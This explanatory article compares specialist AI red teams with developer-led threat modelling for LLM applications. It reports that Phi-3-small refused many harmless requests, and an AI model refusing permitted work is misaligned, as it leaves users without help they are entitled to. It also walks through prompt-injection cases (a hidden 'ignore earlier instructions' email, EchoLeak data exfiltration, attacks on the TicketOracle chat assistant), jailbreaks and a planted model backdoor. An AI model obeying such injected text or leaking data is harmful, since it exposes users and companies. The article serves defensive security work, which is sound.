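# How security teams and AI developers divide the work of finding weaknesses in language-model applications

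## What an LLM application is, how it can be attacked and who builds it

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. An LLM application is a product that connects an LLM to other software, such as a database, a mailbox or a payment system. Customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and programs that summarise a user's email are examples. These applications can fail because of the model, the ordinary code around it, or the way developers have connected the two. Experts in models and experts in computer security often work in different teams, so an organisation has to decide who looks for weaknesses in these products, who repairs them, and at what stage.

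Some weaknesses are security problems, which could let an attacker gain data, access or control. Others are safety problems, where the application produces harmful output or behaviour, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice to a user in distress. An ordinary user can run into a safety problem by accident, without an attacker being involved.

### The parts of an LLM application

The model takes in text and produces text. Developers steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the application places before the user's input. Many applications also look up documents relevant to the user's question and paste passages from them into the same prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Many give the model tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a calendar or sending a message. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the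 surrounding code carries it out with whatever permissions the developers gave it. That code also logs users in, assembles the prompt and displays the answer.

In *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, security consultant GTKlondike diagrams an LLM application as four elements: outside sources of text (users, websites, email bodies), the model, the functions on the server, and the private data. A trust boundary, where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted part, separates the model from each of the other elements. Web developers already know to distrust user input. GTKlondike also distrusts the model's output, because whoever supplies the input can shape the output, and so wants checks on everything that passes from the model to the functions and the data. Those checks have to sit outside the model because it cannot itself enforce who may see which document.

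### An email assistant and a stranger's message

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that summarises their email. When an employee asks what needs attention this morning, the application's code fetches the recent messages, adds them to a prompt that already holds the system prompt and the employee's question, sends it to the model and shows the reply. Anyone who knows the employee's address can therefore put text into that prompt. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of testing at Microsoft, describes an attack in which a scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction to ignore earlier instructions and output a malicious link. The employee then finds the link in a summary from a tool the company provided, and may well click on it.

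This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The attacker doesn't need an account with the application. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means inducing a model to break its safety rules, though one attack can do both. They also point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an application that can write to a database. Similarly, the scammer can mislead the employee even if the email assistant can only display a summary, but may also be able to get confidential documents out of the company if the assistant can search files and send messages.

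Attackers have begun to try this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes messages analysed by Barracuda, an email-security company. The messages carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text for the reader's AI assistant, which might then present the message as legitimate or urgent. The report is evidence that attackers use the method, but it provides little information about how often it works, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

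In 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's mail and files, send confidential information to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. According to the reconstruction in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the email's wording got past a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch injections. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and wrote an answer containing the web address of an image, with the confidential data encoded in the address. The user's software then fetched the image automatically through a Microsoft service on its list of permitted sites. Aim reported the problem privately in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a full fix in May. Microsoft knew of no case in which the problem had been exploited against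 customers. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

### Weaknesses in the model, in ordinary code and in the join

A weakness lies in the model when the model's own behaviour causes it, whatever software surrounds the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when they overlaid the same kind of instruction on an image. They attributed this to insufficient safety training. An application developer can filter the model's inputs and outputs, but only someone who can train the model can remove the fault at its source.

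Some weaknesses are in ordinary code and would exist even if the product contained no language model. Microsoft tested an AI application that processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing component. The old version allowed server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a company's server send requests for them, usually with access to internal systems that the public internet cannot reach. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the testers scanned the services behind the application, uploaded a malicious video file they had crafted and checked the replies for details of internal resources. The developers fixed the flaw by updating FFmpeg and moving it into an isolated environment with no network access.

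That attack required no clever prompt, and a tester who only wrote prompts would have had little chance of finding the flaw. Guides to LLM security often leave such flaws out. GTKlondike assumes that the surrounding application already follows standard advice on web security. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, covers only the attacks that machine-learning models newly make possible. These limits are reasonable in a short guide, but a team that relied on either guide alone would miss the FFmpeg problem.

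Weaknesses in the connection between the model and the rest of the application are harder to assign to anyone. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) shows how an attacker can reach eight long-known web flaws through a language model. It draws on documented cases for five of them: SQL injection (smuggling commands to a database), cross-site scripting (running hostile code in another user's browser), template injection, command injection, and insecure direct object reference (handing over a record without checking that the person asking is entitled to it). The other three scenarios are constructed by analogy. In one documented case, a shop's chatbot took an order number from a customer's message and passed it to a lookup function. The function never checked whose order it was, so an outsider could ask in plain English for other customers' email addresses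 and shipping details.

One could call that a plain coding error, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian agree that the model usually does not create the underlying flaw. But the model gives attackers a way to reach it. A developer may leave checks out of an internal function, believing that only trusted code will call it, and then connect it to a model that passes on any stranger's request.

To measure how much depends on the model, they built TicketOracle, a mock concert-ticket site with a chat assistant whose only tool fetched any web address it was given. The same machine ran an administrative interface that could list user records and delete accounts. This interface accepted connections only from that machine, so the assistant's tool could reach it but an outsider could not. In four direct scenarios, the attacker used the chat window to make the assistant probe for internal services, read out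 user records, delete data, or trigger an action that returned no visible reply. In a fifth, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about the concert. They ran each scenario ten times on each of seven models in April 2026.

With no restrictions in the system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B carried out the attacker's request in all 40 direct trials, DeepSeek R1 in 37, Qwen3 Coder in 36, Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 17 and GPT-oss 120B in 13. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Adding a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt, with an instruction to refuse all others, stopped every direct attack. With the planted review, which was disguised as an official extension of the list, successful attacks fell from five in ten to none on GPT-oss but rose from six to ten on Llama, and stayed at zero on the other five models.

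Ten trials are few, and they were not independent, since each set of ten took place within one conversation. Newer models have also replaced several of those tested, so the exact rates have little lasting value. The variation between models matters more, because the code and its vulnerability stayed the same throughout while the attacker's success in the direct trials ranged from none to complete. A team that switched to a cheaper model could therefore expose a vulnerability that its old model had happened to keep attackers from exploiting, without changing the code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend fixing the application so that the model names a concert and ordinary code decides which address to contact.

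### Why models do not reliably separate instructions from data

A database engine can keep commands and data apart. SQL injection became rare once developers adopted better practices such as parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the engine treats anything a user supplies as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security professionals against expecting an equivalent defence for prompts. A model receives the system prompt, an employee's question and a stranger's email as one run of text, and its only operation is to predict what comes next.

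Model providers label the parts of a prompt by source and train models to give some parts priority. This helps, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a text sounds, even when its label indicates a different source. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible when instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof does not rule out perfect prevention in models with a different design, or defences that stop most attacks. Further training is the most promising of those defences, but a team that uses a model hosted by another company can act only in its own application, because it cannot retrain the model (*ResumeShield*, 2026).

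Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and may repeat private information from its input. This is a planning assumption, not an estimate of how often such outputs occur. Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attack on the ticket site, but a designer can't be sure it would refuse an attack worded differently. nccdavid reaches much the same position by treating the model itself as a potential attacker, to be kept away from anything an attacker should not have. Deep, Emmons and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI-testing tools, tested nine set-ups in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). Only two had no recorded leak from the system prompt, and in both, application code checked each of the model's replies before the user saw it.

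David C passes on a simple version of the principle, which is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this means that while a stranger's message is in the email assistant's prompt, the model should have only the tools the company would give that stranger. This makes the assistant less convenient, because the employee can no longer ask it to read an outside message and act on it in one step.

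### Who can see and change what

Six kinds of specialist work on an LLM application. Companies divide the work differently, and in a small firm one person may fill several roles, but a typical division is as follows.

| Role | Usually sees | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Product developer | The surrounding code, system prompt, tools and logs | All of these, including the permissions of each tool |
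| Machine-learning engineer | The model's test results and the data used for retrieval or further training | The choice of model, the retrieval method, and the model's training where the provider allows it |
| Security engineer | Networks, accounts and incidents across many products | Access rules, network limits and monitoring, but seldom a product's code |
| AI red teamer | The running product as an attacker meets it, and sometimes its design | Nothing in the product; reports findings |
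| Responsible-AI staff | Policies on harmful content and the results of safety tests | The definition of unacceptable output |
| Outside model provider | The model's training and built-in safeguards | The model itself, even after customers have built on it |

The product team consists of developers, machine-learning engineers and the managers who run the product. Security engineers belong to the security team, which reviews, tests and defends many products. Some companies also have an AI red team, a permanent group separate from the product teams that attacks AI products to find their weaknesses. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes. A finding is a weakness the red team reports, together with the steps that demonstrate it and its likely effect.

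*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for LLM applications, concludes that no single party has a complete view of such a system's behaviour or risks. It adds that providers keep changing models after release, so an inspected system may differ from the one running a week later. In the case of the email assistant, the provider could train the model to resist hidden instructions, but does not know that this customer has connected it to a mailbox full of contracts. The developer knows that and can remove the tool for sending messages, but cannot retrain the model. A security engineer can block connections to unknown sites without having read the system prompt. The red teamer can prove that the attack works, but must then persuade somebody else to act.

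### Four ways of looking for weaknesses

Threat modelling means setting out what a system does, who might attack it and how, and what to do about those attacks. It needs only a description of the system, so a team can do it before writing any code. The resulting document is called a threat model.

In penetration testing, security specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission and within an agreed scope. They look mainly for known kinds of flaw in software (such as the one in FFmpeg), networks and access controls.

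Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker, or as a user who encounters a failure by accident. Definitions differ on whether to include the accidental user. Bullwinkel and colleagues do, whereas NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, describes red-team testing as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities. Its general guidance on evaluations does not cover red-team testing.

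Benchmarking runs a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers, so that testers can compare models or track one model over time. It is the easiest of the four to automate, but consistent practices are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency. A benchmark measures harms that its makers had in mind. Red teaming takes far more human effort but can find harms that nobody had listed or that arise only in a particular product.

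A developer could write the email assistant's threat model before writing any code, or a security engineer could write it during a review. The assistant's developers could attack it every week, or outsiders could attack it once, shortly before launch. Who should do the threat modelling, who should attack the assistant, who should fix it, and when should each happen?

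## First view: a specialist AI red team attacks and the product team repairs

One approach is for a specialist AI red team to attack the company's products and for the product teams to fix the weaknesses it finds. Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA each have such a red team, and Microsoft's is the best documented of the three.

### The case for a standing team

Few people have all the skills the work can require. In Help Net Security's interview *Google's AI Red Team* (2023), Daniel Fabian, the head of Google's red teams, said that recruiters would struggle to find anyone skilled at both breaking into systems and model poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training so that it misbehaves. Google instead pairs hackers with machine-learning specialists. A company with hundreds of products can't put such a pair in every product team, but it can staff one team that moves from product to product.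 Its ordinary security staff may not be able to do this work. NVIDIA, which has trained security staff at the Black Hat conference, reported that many security teams had to evaluate AI products without the necessary skills.

The skills may be less rare than this suggests, at least for the most common attacks. In *How Google Does It*, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) write that prompt injection and many other attacks don't require advanced training in computer science or mathematics. They consider the ability to think like an attacker most important, and most security red teams already have it. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often worked as well as, and sometimes better than, gradient-based attacks, which use calculations inside the model to find an input that makes it misbehave. The scarcity of skills is therefore a better argument for a team of experienced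 attackers than for a team of machine-learning researchers.

Attackers also combine weaknesses that different specialists would look for. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the testers first used prompt injections in a language rare in training data to identify the application's internal Python functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to generate a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

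Harang (2024), in *Practical LLM Security*, describes a similar attack at NVIDIA. The application answered questions about a data set by having a model write Python code. A model first checked that each question was on topic, and the code ran in a restricted version of Python. The application also showed users intermediate results, including those of the topic check, so an attacker could see how each step had responded. The attack wrapped a malicious command in several layers of text. One layer got past the topic check, and others led the model to write code that indirectly reached a forbidden system module and could run any command on the server. A tester may have needed to understand both prompts and Python to get past the topic check and the code restrictions.

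A standing team can apply what it learns from one product to the next. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (2025) lists the most significant weaknesses the team found in assessing dozens of applications. Developers ran model-written code without isolating it, set loose permissions on documents the model could retrieve, and displayed links and images from the model's output, which could carry private data to an attacker's server. A product team may never have seen any of these weaknesses, but the red team can check for all of them on its first day. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, add that red teams should try each new technique on systems they have already tested.

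Other red teamers seem to learn these lessons more easily than developers do. A researcher published the trick with links and images in mid-2023, and NVIDIA's team was still finding applications vulnerable to it in October 2025.

### Microsoft's AI red team and its record

Microsoft established its AI Red Team in 2018, building on its existing red-team work. At first the team looked for traditional security flaws and for ways to fool older kinds of machine-learning model. In 2021 it still worked mainly on application security. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Microsoft began releasing LLM applications, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023. The team increasingly looked for safety harms, while still testing for data theft, leaked credentials and remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine.

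Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. About three quarters were therefore applications or parts of applications rather than standalone models. The pace has since risen, from 67 operations in 2024, as the news site DIGIT reported, to more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

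Even so, the team can attack only a minority of what Microsoft releases. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features before release. One operation can cover several products, and the periods overlap only in part, but the gap is far too large for either fact to explain. Microsoft says in its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that the central team takes the highest-risk systems. Product teams also red team their own systems before launch, with tools and guidance from the specialists.

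Counts of operations measure the team's effort, but Bullwinkel and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, don't report how many weaknesses the team found or how many the product teams repaired. Microsoft couldn't count the weaknesses the team missed, because those come to light only when someone else finds them, as Aim Security did with the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft also paid outside researchers for 2,531 reports of flaws in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, though these reports covered its software in general, not only AI.

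A company also can't learn from its own record how another arrangement would have performed. It would have to give similar products to a central team and to their own developers, then compare what each group found and what the search cost. Microsoft's paper instead offers five case studies that its authors selected. They are good evidence that a specialist team can find serious weaknesses, but they don't establish that only a specialist team could have found them. For example, an automatic check for outdated components might have found the old video software that allowed the server-side request forgery.

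### Working backwards from the harm

Microsoft's testers describe every attack in the same set of terms. In one operation, they examined how a scammer could connect a leading LLM to speech software and use it to defraud people in conversation. The terms apply to that operation as follows.

| Term | Meaning | In the scam operation |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | A leading LLM |
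| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics | The main stages of the attack | Gain access to the model, then get past its defences |
| Techniques | The method for each stage | The model's programming interface, then a jailbreak |
| Procedure | The steps that reproduce the attack | Assure the model that the scheme will harm nobody, supply it with persuasion tactics, and connect it to software that recognises and produces speech |
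| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | Insufficient safety training |
| Impact | The harm that could follow | Financial loss or identity theft |

The testers match tactics and techniques, where they can, to ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods from the non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. This gives security engineers who have never tested a model some familiar terms. The product team also needs the procedure, because it has to repeat the attack to learn whether a repair has worked. One attack may exploit several weaknesses, and a single weakness may need more than one repair.

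The actor can also be an ordinary user, a case that a security template covering only attackers would leave out. Microsoft's testers posed as a user who had lost a loved one, and as one who spoke of self-harm, to see how chatbots respond to people in distress. In another operation, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying gender, generated 50 images for each prompt, and labelled the genders by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker extracts it deliberately.

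The testers start with impact, although it comes last in the description. They ask what harm the system could do in the real world, then work backwards to how someone could cause it. For the email assistant, the worst result might be that confidential contracts reach an outsider. The assistant would have to read a stranger's text, find the contracts and send them out, so the testers would examine each step. If they started from a list of known jailbreaks, they might spend a day getting the assistant to write rude poems, a result the product team could reasonably ignore.

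Starting from impact also helps testers decide what to skip. A small model may be unable to read base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and digits, so there is little point in hiding instructions that way. The setting matters as much as the model. An LLM that helps people write fiction poses much less risk than the same LLM summarising patients' medical records.

This method's weakness is that testers can only work backwards from a harm they have thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that harms are often hard to anticipate. They also want red teams to explore unfamiliar abilities of new models, such as persuasion, and to define new categories of harm from what they find. The scam operation came from that kind of exploration.

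### Who finds, judges and repairs

Microsoft's red team identifies risks and leaves the repairs to the product teams, which have the resources to make them and decide how to change the code, the permissions or the model. This frees the red team to move on to another product and leaves the choice of repair to people who know what else a repair might break.

Partner teams run safety benchmarks such as ToxiGen, a large public collection of prompts for testing whether models can detect hate speech. The red team concentrates on what the benchmarks leave out. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI works with the red team to define the categories of harmful content, following the company's Responsible AI Standard.

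Those definitions matter because a harmful answer is harder to report than a security flaw. A tester can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and say how serious it is. When a chatbot gives a disturbing answer, the tester may not know why it happened or how often it would happen again, and the product team may not agree that the answer was harmful. Both teams can use a written policy to settle that disagreement.

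Some answers need a specialist to judge them. Microsoft's testers can use an LLM to recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found LLMs less reliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They relied on subject experts in several operations, and are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to users in distress. The guidelines describe the situations to test, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank possible harms by severity.

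### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

A product team can't learn from a single round of testing whether its repairs have worked or caused new problems. Microsoft therefore recommends break-fix cycles, which repeat the attack and the repair until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't believe anyone can make these systems impossible to break, so the aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it.

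*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), Microsoft's account of how it made a family of small language models safer, describes the cycle in detail. Each round had five stages.

1. The developers assembled training examples to teach the model safe behaviour, including new ones that addressed the red team's earlier findings.
2. They trained the model further on a mixture of these and ordinary examples.
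3. They scored several versions on benchmarks and chose which to send to the red team.
4. The red team, working independently of the developers, attacked those versions.
5. The benchmark scores and the red team's findings guided the next round of training.

The red team imitated two kinds of user. One was a typical chatbot user who simply asked for harmful content, and the other used basic codes and published jailbreaks to get around the model's safeguards. The team tried both approaches in single requests and in longer conversations. After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average, on a set of prompts the red team had used.

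This is encouraging, but the red team's findings had also shaped the training, so the models may have improved most against the kinds of attack the red team had already found. Microsoft reports that repeated rounds reduced many more risks than a single round of training typically can, but it doesn't give figures for a single round. According to its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft's researchers have found that commonly used red-teaming metrics can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

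Some attacks still worked on a later model. When the red team tested Phi-3.5-MoE in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the model typically refused direct requests for harmful content and withstood common jailbreaks. But when testers drew it into role-play over several messages, it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

Making a model safer can also make it less useful. On a public test with 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful requests but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% of the harmful requests and 12.4% of the harmless ones. A red team that looked only for harmful answers would prefer Phi-3-small, even though it refused more harmless requests. Someone responsible for the whole product is better placed to choose between them.

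A round can be much shorter in an application, because the product team can take a tool away from the email assistant and let the red team attack again without retraining any model. Because repairs can introduce new risks, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that purple teaming, which means continual attack and defence, may make attacks harder than a single round of red teaming would.

### Help from outside the company

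Siva Kumar (2026), a member of Microsoft's red team, announced the company's External Red Team Alliance on 27 July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Siva Kumar argues that recognising many of the most serious failures of AI systems takes specialist knowledge, fluency in several languages or familiarity with a region, and that no single internal team has all of this.

Microsoft has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, and is building a network of specialists to take part directly in red-teaming operations. The gifts are modest. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports a gift of $25,000 to the University of Washington, and a group at New York University received the same amount (NYU, 2026). The laboratories don't owe Microsoft particular results, so the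 money may lead to better testing methods but doesn't pay for a test of any given product. Microsoft will need the network of specialists for such tests. It already uses outside testers. In the year covered by its 2026 transparency report, it worked with ten firms that have general experience of AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

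The alliance extends the argument about scarce skills to the central team. If no product team can employ every expert it needs, the central team can't either. But a standing team can recognise when it needs an expert, find one and turn the expert's judgement into a finding that developers can use.

### How Google and NVIDIA organise theirs

Google and NVIDIA also built their teams from security testers and machine-learning specialists, but the two companies place these people differently and give them different work. NVIDIA describes its arrangement in *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction*.

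| | Microsoft | Google | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Professional red teamers, with outside experts for specialised subjects | AI specialists, often together with the traditional security red team | Offensive-security professionals and data scientists |
| Place in the company | A central team, independent of the product teams | Under the head of red teaming, who also leads the traditional red team | Part of information security |
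| When it tests | Before launch for the highest-risk systems, with repeated rounds for some models | In exercises prompted by new research and by Google's use of AI in its products | Before systems reach production |

An exercise at Google starts with a description of an attacker's abilities and goals. The AI specialists may need the traditional red team to gain access for them. Fabian gave Help Net Security a fictional example in which the traditional team takes over an employee's account and enters Google's internal systems. From there, the AI team plants a backdoor in a model, so that a chosen word or other trigger makes it misbehave.

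Google's exercises test its defenders as well as its products. The red team keeps a detailed log, and afterwards the defenders compare it with what they noticed at the time. The rules limit the team to systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages, and forbid it to bribe or threaten anyone or to access real customer data. The team creates artificial accounts to attack instead. The results go to the teams that own the systems, to the staff who detect and respond to attacks, and to Google's leadership. When a weakness has no simple repair, the red team works with Google's researchers on new defences, so it has a larger part in finding remedies than Microsoft's formula suggests.

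NVIDIA separates attack from repair even less strictly. Harang presented its AI red team and the product-security staff who work on AI as "one team" of twelve people, and described the work as both building and securing LLM applications. For the application that ran model-written Python, the immediate remedy was to block its release, and the longer-term one was to run the code in an isolated environment with no access to outside networks. In its introduction, NVIDIA assigns technical flaws to offensive-security teams, weaknesses in models to machine-learning researchers and harmful uses to responsible-AI teams. The company prefers to keep all three skill sets on the same team or on neighbouring ones, because people learn from one another that way. Its data scientists have been credited with finding software flaws, and its security testers have contributed to academic papers.

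The three companies also differ in how broadly they use the term "red teaming". At Microsoft it includes searching for prompts that produce harmful answers. Fabian and Crisp reserve the term for simulating a complete attack by someone with a definite goal, and call the search for individual bad prompts adversarial testing. They expect the engineering teams that build Google's AI products to do enough adversarial testing themselves, with the red team's exercises as a supplement.

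## Second view: developers look for weaknesses themselves, with security staff in support

In a second approach, the product team is mainly responsible for finding weaknesses. Its developers write the threat model, test their own application and fix what they find. The security team trains them, answers their questions and reviews their work.

### The case for the product team

Developers far outnumber security specialists. BSIMM, the Building Security In Maturity Model, is a long-running survey of how companies secure their software. Its fifteenth edition covers 121 organisations with 11,100 security professionals, 270,000 developers and about 96,000 applications, according to Black Duck, the security company that publishes it. That is roughly 24 developers and nearly nine applications for each security professional. Security Boulevard's *[Infographic] BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019) gave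 an average of 73 developers for each member of a central software-security group, a narrower count of specialists. Neither edition reports how many of the specialists knew anything about language models.

Developers also know the design. In one of Microsoft's operations, the red team had to use prompt injections in an unusual language just to identify the application's internal functions. The developers had written those functions and could have listed them in a few minutes. Developers know what permissions each function has and which checks they left out to meet a deadline.

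Developers are also there from the first day, when changing the design may only mean redrawing a diagram. For example, the developers of the shop chatbot that gave out other customers' details could have asked, before connecting its lookup function to the model, who would be able to call it. The evidence that catching mistakes early also saves money is less clear than advocates suggest.

### How to write a threat model

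The team starts by drawing a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the team's control. Processes are software that does something with data, data stores keep it, and data flows carry it between elements. The team then marks the trust boundaries and pays most attention to the flows that cross them.

Next, the team asks what could go wrong with each element. STRIDE, a checklist developed at Microsoft, lists six kinds of threat. In a version called STRIDE-per-element, the team considers only the threats that normally apply to each kind of element.

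| Category | What the attacker does | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be another person or system | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Changes data or software without permission | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Acts in a way that nobody can later trace or prove | External entities, processes, data stores |
| Information disclosure | Reads something they have no right to read | Processes, data stores, data flows |
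| Denial of service | Stops legitimate users from using the system | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers that nobody gave them | Processes |

This usually produces more threats than the team can deal with, so it ranks them by likelihood and harm. Developers rarely have figures for likelihood, but they can ask what access an attacker would need. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI and compared their answers with the six attacks that researchers study most. All six were relevant in practice, but researchers often assumed attackers had more access than companies allow, such as the ability to alter a large share of the training data. The survey covered machine learning in general. An LLM application that reads outside email is one of the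 easier cases to judge, because the attacker needs only an address.

For each threat near the top of the list, the team decides whether to remove the feature, add a defence, pass the risk to somebody else through a contract, or accept it. Finally, the team names an owner, the person or group who will carry out that decision.

### The email assistant, worked through

Suppose the company now wants its email assistant to search files and send messages as well as summarise mail. The diagram has three external entities: the employee, the stranger who sends it email, and the model, which an outside provider hosts. The processes are the application's own code, the file-search function and the sending function. The data stores are the mailbox, the company's files and a log.

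The stranger's email arrives in the mailbox and then goes to the model as part of the prompt. The model returns either an answer, which the code displays on the employee's screen, or a request to use one of the two functions. The file search function reads the company's files, and the sending function can send messages to anyone.

One trust boundary lies between the stranger and the mailbox. Another surrounds the model, and a third surrounds the files, because not every employee is allowed to read every document. The team then works through the elements and might produce this list.

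| Threat | STRIDE category | Skill needed to spot it | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger poses as the finance director, and the assistant lists the message as urgent | Spoofing | Email security | Label messages that fail the mail server's checks on the sender | Security team |
| Hidden text in an email puts a malicious link in the summary | Tampering | Prompt injection | Remove links from summaries | Product developers |
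| The assistant sends a message, and nobody can establish whose text prompted it | Repudiation | Investigating incidents | Log every function request along with the emails then in the prompt | Product developers |
| File search returns salary records that the employee may not see | Information disclosure | Ordinary access control | Run each search with the employee's own permissions | Security team |
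| A stranger sends thousands of long emails, and the assistant slows down or runs up a large bill | Denial of service | Running online services | Limit the amount of text in each request | Product developers |
| Hidden text makes the assistant find contracts and send them to a stranger | Elevation of privilege | Prompt injection and function permissions | Withdraw both functions while an outside message is in the prompt | Product developers |
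| The provider's new model follows hidden instructions that the old one ignored | None | Machine learning | Repeat the injection tests before changing models | Machine-learning engineers |

The theft of contracts ranks first because any stranger can attempt it and the company can't get the contracts back. The flood of emails probably ranks last, because employees can read their own mail for an afternoon. Recognising four of the seven threats takes only ordinary knowledge of software or security. The other three require some understanding of language models, though a developer could learn enough about prompt injection from published examples to recognise two of them.

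The product manager might reject the response to the top threat because it makes the assistant less convenient. The team could then let the assistant draft replies but require the employee to press "send". This defence is weaker, because a busy employee may approve a message without reading it, but it is better than letting the model send messages without approval.

The developers can also turn most rows of the table into tests. For example, they might send the assistant an email containing hidden instructions and check whether it tries to run a file search. They can repeat that test whenever they change the system prompt or add a function, without waiting for a specialist.

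STRIDE is a list of security threats, so it doesn't cover an assistant that leaves a deadline out of a summary by mistake. GTKlondike argues that a model's invented answers are a known limitation to plan around, not a vulnerability. That classification may be right, but the employee can still miss the deadline. The team therefore needs a separate list of safety problems, and the responsible-AI staff are better placed than the security team to help write it.

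### A threat model for a medical assistant

*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) applied STRIDE to a much larger design, adapted from openCHA, an open-source health assistant that plans how to answer a patient's or doctor's question, fetches medical records and consults outside sources. The diagram of the design had five external entities, seven processes, four data stores, 33 data flows and eight trust boundaries.

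They looked for three types of threat, which they argue a team should consider together because one attack may combine them. For example, an attacker might steal a password first and then attack the model. Conventional threats, such as stolen passwords, could affect any software. Adversarial threats target machine-learning models, for example by copying a model through repeated queries. Conversational threats, chiefly prompt injection, work through the text the model reads.

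They had to decide what kind of element a language model is, and they drew it as a process because in their design the hospital runs its own copy of the model. All six STRIDE categories apply to a process. If they had drawn a data store, STRIDE-per-element wouldn't have prompted them to consider spoofing or elevation of privilege. If the hospital had used a model hosted by another company, they would have drawn an external entity and looked mainly for spoofing and repudiation.

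The choice matters for the email assistant, whose model is hosted elsewhere. A team that followed the checklist mechanically would ask two questions about the model, and neither would lead it to prompt injection. To find that threat, the team would have to examine the flows into the model and the functions that act on its output, as in the table above.

Prompt injection appeared in the medical system both where the user's text entered the web application and at the model. Security staff could filter the text as it entered, and data scientists could train the model to resist the injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi warn that these groups often work independently, which can leave the defences incomplete. A shared diagram at least shows each group where the other's defence should be.

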